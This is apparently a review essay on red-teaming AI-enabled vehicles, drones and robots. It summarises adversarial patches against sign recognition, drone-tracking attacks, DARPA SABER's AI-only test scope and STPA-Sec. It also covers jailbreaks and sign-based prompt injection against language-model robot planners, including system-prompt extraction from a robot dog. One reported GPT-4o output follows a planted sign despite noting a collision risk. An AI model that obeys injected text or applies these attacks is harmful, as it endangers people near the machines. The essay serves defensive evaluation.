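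One car recognized stop signs, two recognized speed-limit signs, and one recognized both, which gave five functions to attack. With three attacks and two public detectors, that made 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving at 5 mph (8 km/h).

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, labeled C2. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on detectors other than the one used to prepare the pattern.

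The earlier transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on all four cars here, although its designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from C2 all three times.

This test measured the effect on the car's sign-recognition system, including everything it does after detection, but not on braking or speed. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. A human drove, so the test can't show whether any car would have run a stop sign by itself.

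The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. Their evidence covers only four car models, but the estimate counts all sales of the five brands those cars may have come from, as if every model of a brand used the same system.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues tested the cars' memory by showing a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, removing it, waiting 20 to 60 seconds, and driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and deleted it only after passing the place where it had stood. An object tracker, by contrast, typically deletes an object within three seconds after it disappears.

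This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. An attack that hides a sign must succeed every time, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. The probability of this is

pᵐ

With ten chances and a 90% success rate at each, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An attack that shows the car a false sign needs to succeed only once, with probability

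1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Here an attack that fools the detector only 20% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It is therefore more likely to succeed than the attack that fools the detector 90% of the time, which will usually fail.

The researchers calculate the number of chances from the distance d at which the car normally starts to detect the sign, its speed v, and the time t that it needs to memorize a detection:

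m = d / (vt)

Success rates vary with distance, so they divide the approach into n ranges. With a success rate of fᵢ in range i, their measures for a hiding attack (SysHA) and an appearing attack (SysAA) are

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

They applied these formulas to white-box attacks on public detectors, averaging over common road speeds and a range of memorization times:

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
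|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has an appearing version, which succeeded only about a third as often per frame as the hiding version. With memory, the estimate for the appearing version is 87.6%, almost twice that of the hiding version, so success per frame ranks the two attacks in the wrong order.

These differences are so large because the example treats the ten moments as independent. The car sees the same printed pattern under the same light throughout its approach, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If each attack either worked at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 20%. The true rates probably lie between these figures and the ones that assume independence.

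Memory also doesn't explain the commercial results very well. The table shows what happened with each function:

| Car and sign | Remembers the sign? | Successful combinations, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 |

C2 remembered stop signs and was the only car that any attack fooled, while C1 had no such memory and resisted every attack. The researchers call memory one potential major factor. A simpler explanation for C1 is that patterns prepared on public detectors did not fool its detector, and the same may be true of the other cars.

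The low speed of the rooftop test may also have made the cars with memory look safer than they would be on the road. Suppose a car normally detects a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to memorize it. It has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 35 mph. An attack with a 90% success rate per chance would then hide the sign about 24% of the time at 5 mph and 82% of the time at 35 mph.

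An ordinary tracker can have the opposite effect. ShapeShifter worked only at the lowest speed because a slow car records more frames close to the sign, so the attack could cause enough consecutive misses for the tracker to drop the sign. A red team needs to know how the machine uses past detections before assuming that a slow test understates or overstates an attack's effect.

An off-road vehicle's equivalent of sign memory would be a terrain map that keeps detected obstacles until the vehicle has passed them. This would help a red team trying to slow the vehicle, since one false detection of a rock could be enough to cause a detour, but hiding a real rock would be much harder.

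### When one model does most of the driving

The cars in the stop-sign simulations had a tracker, a planner and a controller between the object detector and the wheels. In an end-to-end driving agent, the trained model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and throttle commands, so few conventional programs remain that could keep an error from affecting the car's motion. The AI component also extends closer to the controls, so its output might be a steering angle instead of a box around a stop sign.

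A component-level test can look like a system-level one. *UniAda* (2026) reports attacks on three driving models, using 14 videos to measure steering error in degrees and speed error in km/h. These are errors in the models' outputs, not measured changes in a car's motion. In a recorded video, a wrong steering angle has no effect on the next frame, so the test can't show whether the car would recover or drift off the road.

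*Off the Rails* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety. It describes a printed patch that attacks end-to-end planners and evaluates the attack on recorded driving logs. For a planner called DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The planned path is clearly more dangerous, but because the drives are recordings, the result doesn't show how the car would have responded to the next frames.

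*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The attacks altered only the camera images. The first blurred them, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabilizer. The second added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and the third made slight digital changes meant to create ghost objects. This was a hidden-box test, in which the attacker could neither query the agents nor see their parameters.

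The agents drove a 1,130-metre route through traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. In the worst cases, the attacks cut the score by about 99%. The table gives some of the results.

| Agent | Attack | Frames attacked | Route completed | Driving score |
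|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | None | 100% | 100 |
| Transfuser | Blur | All | 65% | 0.13 |
| Transfuser | Blur | Every 11th | 100% | 36 |
| Transfuser | Severe interference | All | 0.26% | 0.26 |
| Transfuser | Severe interference | Every 4th | 100% | 100 |
| Interfuser | None | None | 74% | 74 |
| Interfuser | Blur | All | 9% | 1.5 |
| Interfuser | Blur | Every 11th | 100% | 70 |
| Interfuser | Severe interference | Every 11th | 100% | 100 |

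Continuous blur made both agents dangerous. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. But the penalties multiply, so five collisions with other vehicles are enough to reduce the score by 92%. A 99% drop therefore does not mean that the agent could barely drive, and Transfuser still covered nearly two-thirds of the route.

The second near-zero score came under severe interference, when Transfuser committed no infractions because it moved only about three metres. A passenger would much prefer this to 11 collisions, but it would count as a nearly perfect attack under SABER's measure of average speed.

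The other results are erratic. One ghost-object attack did more harm when it altered every fourth frame than when it altered all of them. In five of the 36 attacked conditions, all involving interference attacks, the agent did as well as or better than it had without an attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important. They may be right, but they report only one score per condition, on one route, and acknowledge that the simulation has some randomness. The results show that camera attacks can cause serious failures in these agents, but they aren't enough to rank the weaker attacks.

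Attacks generally reduced Interfuser's performance less than Transfuser's, which the researchers credit to a safety controller that restricts Interfuser's actions. The controller also made Interfuser so cautious that, without any attack, it ran out of time after completing 74% of the route.

"End-to-end" is a matter of degree, because conventional code may still process the model's output before it reaches the car's controls. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines nine open-source agents from a public CARLA competition. In six, including Transfuser and Interfuser, the model can predict a series of points for the car to follow, which a conventional controller turns into commands. Some agents also check the model's output against satellite positioning. If the predicted path points too far away from the next position on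 the route, the agent ignores the prediction and steers towards that position.

The researchers attacked three of the agents with patches placed in the simulated scene. They assumed the attacker knew all the parameters of the vision model but nothing about the rest of the agent. Some patches made the model predict the wrong steering, but the controller or the positioning rule overrode the prediction. Attacks meant to stop the car often worked on several agents, while attacks meant to steer it off course had to be adapted to each one.

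One likely reason is that the positioning rule checks direction but not speed, so it doesn't protect against unnecessary stops. This is encouraging for a SABER team, whose goal on the ground is to slow the vehicle. The rule also relies on genuine satellite signals, so a team allowed to forge those signals as well as place a patch could make the safeguard work against the car.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) sets a harder goal for the attacker. A car drives ahead of the victim and displays patterns on a rear screen, and the attack succeeds only if the victim reaches a destination that the attacker chose. The evaluation uses closed-loop simulated driving tasks and a physical vehicle. This criterion makes the results less ambiguous, because a confused car may crash or stop for many reasons but is unlikely to reach the attacker's chosen destination by accident.

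### Drones that follow people

The rest of the machine absorbed the AI's errors in the stop-sign tests, but it can amplify them in a drone that follows people. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked such drones in real flights in *FlyTrap*, presented at the NDSS conference in February 2026.

The drone's tracking model draws a box around the person in each camera image. The controller keeps the box centred and at a constant size. If the box shrinks, as it does when the person moves away, the controller flies the drone closer. The attacker, who is the person being followed, opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the model draw too small a box.

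As with the stop sign, an object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance. If the model always draws the box at half its proper width, the controller will bring the drone to half its original distance to restore the expected size. The researchers designed the pattern so that the box continues to shrink as the drone approaches, so the drone keeps moving closer. Each error changes the next image in the attacker's favour, and a test on recorded video would not show this effect.

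The attack looked mediocre at component level, where it scored 53.6% on average across four tracking models when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. But on a drone that the researchers built, it succeeded in 100% of real closed-loop flights, bringing the drone close enough to capture it, attack its sensors or make it crash.

The contrast is partly due to the scoring. The 53.6% is an average over lenient and strict requirements for how small the box must be and how confident the model must be in it, not a probability of success in flight. According to the researchers, a pattern that always met the lenient half of the size requirements and never met the strict half would score about 50%, yet it could halve the drone's distance.

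The researchers also tested three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI NEO and HoverAir X1, without access to their models. They demonstrated attacks that ended in capture or a crash, even though the component-level results were weak. When they prepared a pattern on one public model and tried it on another, the average score was 13.1% for one design and 4.0% for the design that was best at drawing the drone in. The attacks on commercial cars had failed almost completely despite much higher transfer rates.

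Part of the effect doesn't require an optimized pattern. An umbrella printed with just a photograph of the tracked person scored 36.0% on average, and against one of the four models it scored slightly higher than the optimized pattern (37.2% against 35.6%). With a different person in a different place, the photograph scored only 12.6%, while the optimized pattern scored 34.0%. All these scores come from recorded video. Testing the photograph in flight as well would show how much of the danger comes from the optimized pattern and how much from a controller that relies on the size of a box.

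## What does an AI-only effect limit reveal, and what does it hide?

An AI-only effect limit, like the one in DARPA's SABER programme, lets the red team alter the AI component and the data that reach it, but nothing downstream. A test under this rule can show how much harm an attacker could do through the AI. It can't show whether the attacker had an easier way to do the same harm, or what would happen if the attacker disturbed the AI and something else at once.

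### Reasons to limit the effect

Suppose a red team breaks into an off-road vehicle's computer, sets the throttle to zero and reports that average speed fell by 100%. The same attack would have worked on a vehicle with no trained model, so the owner learns nothing from it about the risk of adding one. If the team may alter only the camera frames, any loss of speed must come from how the vehicle interprets images.

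An AI-only effect limit isolates the AI risk only roughly. False sensor data can also stop a vehicle that detects obstacles with hand-written code, as a laser did in low-speed tests by Sato and colleagues. To find the risk that exists only because of a trained model, the owner needs to compare the machine with a similar one that doesn't have a trained model.

That comparison may even favour the AI. In its slides for bidders, DARPA describes work on adding AI to drones to harden them against electronic warfare, so that a drone can finish its mission without direct human control. The AI gives the enemy a new target, but jamming the pilot's radio link now achieves less. A test limited to attacks on the AI would measure the new weakness but not the reduction in the old one.

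The limit also prevents the team from winning by ordinary sabotage, such as an attack on a poorly protected motor controller. Published work suggests that teams may overlook the AI when nobody makes them look at it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers mentioned a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the system for weaknesses or using ordinary cyber exploits. The contrast is probably due in part to how the reviewers sorted the papers, since a paper about attacking a model would normally count as AI red-teaming. Many of the systems in the cyber papers may also have had no AI to attack.

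The limit also helps with repairs, because different people fix different weaknesses. Engineers can often correct a software flaw with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have made little progress on preventing inputs that fool image classifiers, despite studying them for over a decade. A report of only AI findings can go to the people who collect the data and train the model, and they can plan for months of work instead of a quick patch. But an attack through the AI may expose a flaw in the surrounding software, so the data and model teams aren't always the right people to receive the report.

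Finally, the limit directs effort to a kind of test that the US military has been poorly equipped to do. In March 2025, DARPA set out six stages of military cybersecurity testing, from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment. For AI security it listed only three preliminary stages, the last of which was finding vulnerabilities in isolation. It also said that the military lacked a testing ground, adequate tools and proper certification guidelines for AI red teams.

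The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect three months before DARPA's slides, requires survivability tests of AI-enabled systems to include data poisoning, evasion and extraction. The military was therefore already obliged to run such tests, but it mainly lacked a way to carry them out in the field. The manual also requires testers to evaluate how the model interacts with other components, its human operators and the system as a whole. An exercise with an AI-only limit can meet the first requirement but only part of the second.

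### Reasons to test the whole system

Sinha and colleagues make the main argument against separating AI from other software. Real attackers exploit the weakest component, whether or not it is AI. A red team is meant to imitate such attackers, so it fails at its purpose if it may attack only the AI or only the conventional software. The researchers criticize AI red teams for ignoring easier ways to achieve the same result.

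They add that the security of the parts doesn't determine the security of the whole. Components that are safe individually can interact dangerously, and engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. For example, an easily fooled image model may do little damage in a vehicle that also checks its path with lidar, while a much better model could be more dangerous in a vehicle that relies on it alone.

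The paper also presents the opposing view, that AI and conventional software differ in kind and need separate tests, bug bounties and centres for reporting flaws. Supporters worry that cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that the two have the same kinds of vulnerabilities even if the systems differ in kind. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which describes AI failures as harder to predict and explain, and often impossible to patch. Those differences are good reasons to have specialists in AI failures.

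The paper's practical proposal is more moderate. It recommends that cyber and AI red teams each gain the other's expertise, and that the owner and the red team agree on rules of engagement that define the scope of each exercise. An effect limit is one such rule. The paper's argument is therefore a strong objection to an owner testing only the AI, but a much weaker one to a single narrow exercise within a wider programme.

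*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) similarly recommends "micro-level" tests of the model alongside "macro-level" red-teaming of the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. It also recommends using knowledge of where the system will operate to guide the model tests, and reassessing the system's risks when a new weakness is found in the model.

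Their first stage includes asking whether the system needs AI at all, a question unlikely to come up in an AI-only exercise. On a flat, well-mapped supply route, a vehicle might manage with lidar and a fixed map. If so, removing the image model would be a better response to a successful attack than retraining it.

Neither paper reports an experiment comparing teams with and without an effect limit on the same system. Majumdar and colleagues mainly discuss generative AI, such as chatbots, and concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI. Their claims about vehicles and drones are therefore indirect.

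A committee of the National Academies judged that in military systems, traditional threats such as software flaws, insiders and network weaknesses "frequently dominate" the new threats to AI, and that attacks on software and networks may be the larger risk. This is expert opinion, not based on incident counts. The committee also warned that an adversary can attack an AI system through its surroundings even if its cyber defences are strong. As an owner fixes the ordinary weaknesses, the AI will make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

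### One Tesla, two kinds of attack

Tencent Keen Security Lab has used both kinds of attack on the same car. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three attacks on a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system.

| Attack | Point of manipulation | Effect | Within an AI-only limit? | Tesla's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
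| Remote steering after a break-in | Steering commands | Researchers steered the car with a gamepad | No | Already fixed by software updates |
| Image on a screen in front of the car | Scene in view of the camera | Wipers started in dry weather | Yes | Not a real-world situation or a safety issue |
| Small stickers on the road | Scene in view of the camera | Car drove into the oncoming lane | Yes | Not a real-world concern, because the driver can take over |

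The steering attack is a historical case. Tesla told the researchers that it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the attack in 2017 and released another security update in 2018, both before they reported this work. The lab says its break-in worked on version 2018.6.1 and that Tesla fixed the flaw in version 2018.24.

An AI-only limit would have excluded the steering attack, the only one Tesla treated as a security flaw, and kept the two attacks on camera-image interpretation that Tesla dismissed. A conventional cybersecurity test might have found the steering flaw and missed the other two weaknesses. Scope also affected what Tesla would pay for. According to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, a trade-press report, Tesla said the findings did not qualify for its bug bounty, which paid up to $15,000. Enrique Dans, a business-school professor, told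 the outlet that the stickers were more like a booby trap than a software bug.

Tesla's answer about the stickers depends on an attentive driver. That may have been reasonable for a driver-assistance system, but it would not apply to an off-road vehicle with nobody in it.

The case also shows how access affects an attacker's choice of method. While developing their attacks, the researchers fed altered images directly to the Autopilot computer. An attacker with that much control who wanted to steer the car would have had little reason to use false images, because the steering commands gave direct control, even at high speed when adaptive cruise control was on. The sticker attack needed a suitable junction and a car that was steering itself, but the attacker could use cheap, easily available materials and never had to break into the target car.

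However, the researchers relied on a break-in to design the sticker and screen attacks, because they learned how the vision software worked by studying an Autopilot computer they controlled. SABER's rule permits such preparation. If an owner instead banned all break-ins to focus on the AI, the team might never learn enough to design the stickers.

The lab's findings also complicate the argument about repairs. To hide a real lane marking from the car, the researchers needed additions that a driver would probably notice. They suspect this was because Tesla had trained the model on many broken and partly covered lanes. Inconspicuous stickers were enough to make the car detect a false lane. The lab argues that the car should have recognized that this lane led into oncoming traffic and disregarded the lane. Engineers could add such a check outside the lane-recognition model, so people other than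 the model's developers would need the report too.

### When is the AI the best target?

The owner should judge whether an attacker would bother with the AI by comparing it with other targets that attacker could reach. The comparisons below are judgments about an off-road vehicle and a drone, not test results.

| Attacker's position and aim | Attack through the AI | Alternative | Probably the better choice |
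|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on the trail, wants to block it | Patterned board | Felled tree | Felled tree |
| Alone on the trail, wants to stop the driverless vehicle but let others pass | Patterned board | Felled tree | Patterned board |
| On the vehicle's computer, wants a crash now | Altered camera frames | Altered steering commands | Steering commands |
| On the vehicle's computer, wants to cause delays for months without being noticed | Slightly altered frames or model | Altered throttle commands | Frames or model |
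| In the training-data store, wants the vehicles to misbehave | Poisoned data | Deleted data | Poisoned data |
| Near a drone that flies itself when it loses contact | False sensor data | Radio jamming | False sensor data |

The AI is the most attractive target for an attacker who can't reach the controls, needs the failure to look accidental, or wants to affect only some machines.

These answers change when the owner improves the defences. Suppose the motors start rejecting commands without a valid digital signature from the controller. An intruder who can edit messages on the onboard network but can't produce the signature can no longer crash the vehicle directly. The camera frames may then be the best target left. An AI-only test can therefore be useful even where the AI isn't yet the easiest part to attack, because it gives the owner an idea of what attackers could still do after the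 easier routes are closed.

### Working back from a loss

The comparison is easier if the owner starts with the harm to prevent instead of the component to test. STPA-Sec, the security version of the safety method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, works this way. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses, then the hazards that could lead to them, the unsafe control actions that could create each hazard, and the attacks that could cause those actions. An unsafe control action is a command that is dangerous in the circumstances, or a failure to give a command that the machine needs. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, notes that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so one repair may prevent both.

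For the off-road vehicle, one unacceptable loss is an injury to a person in its path. The hazard is that the vehicle keeps driving towards someone who is within its stopping distance. At 10 metres per second, with a perception delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², that distance is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 15 metres

The unsafe control action is a failure to brake when a person is 15 metres ahead. Several attacks could cause it or stop the brake command from working:

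| Attack | What it directly alters | Permitted by an AI-only limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern hides the person from the image model | The scene | Yes |
| An intruder removes the person from the camera frames | The model's input | Yes |
| An intruder overloads the processor that perception and planning share | The AI and perhaps the planner | Unclear |
| An intruder deletes the brake command | A command downstream of the AI | No |
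| A jammer blocks a human supervisor's stop signal | The radio link | No |

All five attacks threaten the same person, but the limit clearly permits only two of them. The table also helps in choosing repairs. A separate lidar sensor that can cut power to the motors without going through the planner would help against the first four attacks. A red team that saw only the first two might recommend retraining the image model, which would do nothing about the deleted command.

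Walsh and colleagues tried the method in a wargame about a swarm of surveillance drones guarding a base. A blue team used STPA-Sec to choose defences, while a red team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified version to plan attacks. The red team came up with 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to the system, the blue team had not anticipated 11, and 10 succeeded at least partly. They included adversarial patches and false images, but also radio jamming, draining the drones' batteries and stringing up wires less than a millimetre thick.

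Three of the attacks aimed at the same unsafe outcome, in which a drone raises no alarm about an intruder:

- The red team disguised its people as friendly forces. This failed because the blue team used visual tags to identify its own side.
- It put adversarial patches on its people to hide them from the detector. The wargame couldn't settle whether this would work, so the result was a recommendation for a practical test.
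- It created ambiguous signs of activity elsewhere, which drew the drone away from the real intruder. This succeeded, and the blue team had no defence against it.

The drone in the last attack behaved as designed when it went to investigate. A team that saw its job as fooling the detector could easily have spent all its time on the patches.

The two teams listed the same four losses but numbered them differently. The blue team put death and injury first, while the red team put the loss of sensitive information first. The blue team also missed one of the red team's hazards, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

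The wargame is modest evidence for the method. The slides describe no flights, so the successes appear to be the participants' judgments. Both teams used a form of STPA-Sec, so the wargame doesn't show how many of the attacks a team without it would have found. It does show that people who begin with losses will consider attacks on many parts of a system, including its AI.

### Two ways to misread the result

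An AI-only test can lead readers to overestimate the risk from AI. Suppose an intruder in the test slowed the vehicle by 40% by altering camera frames. The owner might respond by spending a year making the image model more robust. If the same intruder could have set the throttle to zero, that work would barely reduce the harm the intruder could do. The 40% figure is correct, but the test report should also describe the easier throttle attack.

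Readers can also understate the total risk, because the limit excludes some combinations of attacks. The vehicle in the loss example has two protections for a person in its path: automatic braking, which depends on the image model, and a stop signal from a human supervisor. With invented failure rates, and assuming that the two protections fail independently, the chance of a collision is the product of the two rates:

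| Attack | Automatic braking fails | Stop signal fails | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| On the image model | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Radio jamming | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Both | 60% | 100% | 60% |

A red team that attacked only the AI would report a collision rate of 6%, and a team that tested only jamming would report 2%. A cautious reader might add the two and expect about 8%, but the rate for an attacker who did both is 60%. When the attacks happen separately, each protection hides the other's weakness.

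The more an owner relies on backups outside the AI, the more an AI-only test can miss. If the vehicle had no supervisor, the attack on the image model would cause a collision 60% of the time by itself, and jamming would add nothing.

### Can separate tests be combined?

A defender of the limit can reply that the owner can commission both an AI-only exercise and a conventional cybersecurity test, then combine the results. In the invented example, if one team reports that braking fails 60% of the time and the other reports that jamming always blocks the stop signal, the owner can multiply the two failure rates to get 60% without a combined test. The teams must report how often each protection failed, because the two collision rates alone would not be enough.

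The US Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) already requires planners, where applicable, to assess attacks that exploit several weaknesses and attack paths across a system's components at once. They must also evaluate cyberattacks that may lead to cascading effects, including physical ones. But the manual calls for AI experts in the planning group only "as appropriate", so the combined attacks will include attacks on the AI only if someone in the group thinks of them.

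Multiplication is also invalid when one attack changes the conditions for the other. A vehicle that loses its radio link might slow down, stop, or switch to a mode that relies more heavily on its cameras. The 60% failure rate came from a vehicle in normal operation and may be far too high or too low for the new mode. The drones that DARPA describes are an extreme case, because jamming leaves the AI in control. If the AI team never jams the radio and the cyber team stops as soon as the pilot loses control, neither will test the drone while it is jammed and under AI control.

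Some weaknesses lie at the boundary between the two teams' assignments, such as the correct but very long list of obstacles that overloads the planner. The AI team may regard this as a planner fault, while the cyber team may never send the planner such a list because it doesn't test with strange scenes. An owner whose rule is stricter than SABER's could miss this weakness.

Separate tests can also miss mistakes by the people who supervise the machine. A supervisor who can handle either a lost radio link or a vehicle that swerves for no apparent reason might misread the situation when both happen at once. The Department of War asks testers to use representative operators and defenders where practicable, but this would help only if those people face both problems together.

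Testing every combination would soon become a lot of work, since five attacks make 10 pairs and 20 make 190. The analysis of losses can narrow the choice to pairs that defeat two protections against the same harm, or pairs in which one attack changes the machine's operating mode. For the off-road vehicle, the first pair to try would be the loss of the stop signal followed by the attack on the image model, with a dummy in place of the person.

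## What changes when a language model plans the machine's actions?

When a language model plans a machine's actions, an attacker can influence the machine with ordinary words, and the result is often a valid command that correctly functioning controllers carry out. The model's output specifies the machine's next action, whereas an attack on an object detector works only if the wrong label leads to a wrong movement. DARPA's SABER programme does not focus on generative models, so it has not tested its AI-only effect limit on machines planned by language models.

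### Where the model sits

Engineers have put language models into robots in three main ways:

- As a planner, the model receives a task and a description or photograph of the scene. It returns a plan or a short program built from a fixed list of functions, such as walking forward a given distance. Conventional software does the mapping and motor control.
- As a decision-maker, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, picks one command for each camera frame, such as "stop" or "continue".
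- A vision-language-action model turns the instruction and the camera image directly into robot actions. It usually returns a short series of actions, the robot performs the first few, and the model then gets a new image with the same instruction.

The last type resembles an end-to-end driving agent that also takes orders.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a ground robot that uses a language model as its planner. An operator's task goes to a nearby server, which adds a description of the scene, stored history and safety rules. The server sends all of this to a language model in the cloud, which returns a plan. Another program matches each step of the plan to a known skill and sends the commands to the robot by radio.

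In this design, nothing between the operator and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. The server checks the plan's form, but the only safeguard against a harmful plan is the language model's own training, which the attack is designed to defeat. The analysis is theoretical, with no experiments, and a real robot may well have an independent safety check.

### Words as an access route

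The paper traces three chains of events from an attacker's words to unsafe motion. Each starts from a different position:

| Where the words are | What the attacker needs | How the model receives them |
|---|---|---|
| In the instruction | Permission to give the robot tasks, a stolen login, or a way to alter messages | As its task |
| In the camera's view | A place to put a sign or label | As part of the scene |
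| In a tool's output | Control of a service the model consults, such as a map or knowledge base | As information it asked for |

A patterned board placed in front of an object detector can cause a wrong label. A sign also reaches a robot through its surroundings, but it can have a larger effect when a language model plans the robot's actions, because the model may treat the words on the sign as an instruction and change the whole plan.

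Tool outputs are the hardest of the three to trace. If the cloud model calls an outside service while planning, the robot's owner may have no record of the exchange. Nagaraja and colleagues add that the server may store the attacker's words in its memory. The words could then affect plans made after the attacker has left, much as poisoned data in a store affects every retraining.

The survey by Hatami and colleagues covers the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Some of these tools operate physical equipment, and outsiders may run the servers that provide them. The survey cites a 2025 case in which a malicious update made one tool server secretly send an attacker a copy of every email it processed. No physical equipment was involved, but the case shows that attackers already use tool servers as a way in.

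When several robots use the same language model, an attack on one can affect the others. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a single request to GPT-4o-mini chose the actions of several robots. Malicious text in one robot's inputs could also change what the others did. Using a separate request for each robot reduced the problem but did not remove it. A rule that permits attacks on "one robot" may therefore not confine the effects to that robot.

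### RoboPAIR: three robots in 2024

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early tests of jailbreaks on robots. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The paper's method, RoboPAIR, uses one language model to propose prompts and two others to score the responses, one for harmfulness and one for whether the robot could execute the code. It revises the prompt for up to ten rounds.

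They tried seven harmful tasks five times on each of three systems. In the table, "fewer details" means they repeated a refused request without the part that made the harm obvious.

| System | Attacker's knowledge | What counted as success | Plain request | Fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving language model | White-box | A dangerous plan in text for a recorded video | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
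| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Gray-box | The robot acted to bring about the harmful goal | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog | Black-box | The robot physically did what the attacker asked | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

These results don't show how much the attacker's knowledge matters, because the three systems also differ in ways other than access, including how success was measured, and RoboPAIR got a perfect score on all three. No vehicle moved in the Dolphins test, so its 35 successes are component-level, while the successes on the robot dog are physical actions.

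The black-box label also needs qualifying, because the researchers had learned a good deal about the system by the time they gave the dog commands. They first got the dog to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its manufacturer. They used that prompt to search for wordings offline, then spoke the results into the dog's phone app. The test also doesn't show that a passer-by could command the dog by shouting at it.

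Leaving out details worked almost as well as RoboPAIR, so this simple control accounts for most of the effect. Robey and colleagues explain this by noting that whether a robot's action is harmful depends on the situation. Walking forward one metre, for example, is harmless unless someone is standing there. A model that judges only the words of a request can easily miss the danger, so a better refusal policy won't be enough without a check of the robot's surroundings.

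### Signs that redirect a robot

An attacker can use a sign to influence a robot without access to its app. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can query the model and knows its system prompt but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The method chooses the sign's wording and appearance.

In a closed-loop drone simulation, the model had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but went to the other roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

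The researchers also used a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle parked in its path. The correct command was to stop, and the printed sign was meant to make the model proceed. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's command:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

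The vehicle, camera and signs were real, but the researchers scored the model's responses to photographs and did not count collisions. One published GPT-4o response mentioned that the vehicle might hit something but followed the sign anyway. A safeguard that only checks whether the model has detected the obstacle would have missed this error.

They also tested how much knowing the exact camera view helps the attacker. For the drone, signs designed for individual images succeeded 84% of the time on those images but only 48% on new ones. Signs designed to work across many images succeeded about 73% of the time on the images used to design them and 71% on new ones. An attacker who can't predict the drone's approach therefore loses little by using a general sign. A test that supplies the exact images in advance may overstate what a specialized sign can do.

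When the researchers tested the vehicle without an attack, they removed the sign, so they didn't measure what a sign with harmless words would do. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a real table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, with a printed note in view. Three models planned the next move from the photographs, but the arm did not carry out the plans.

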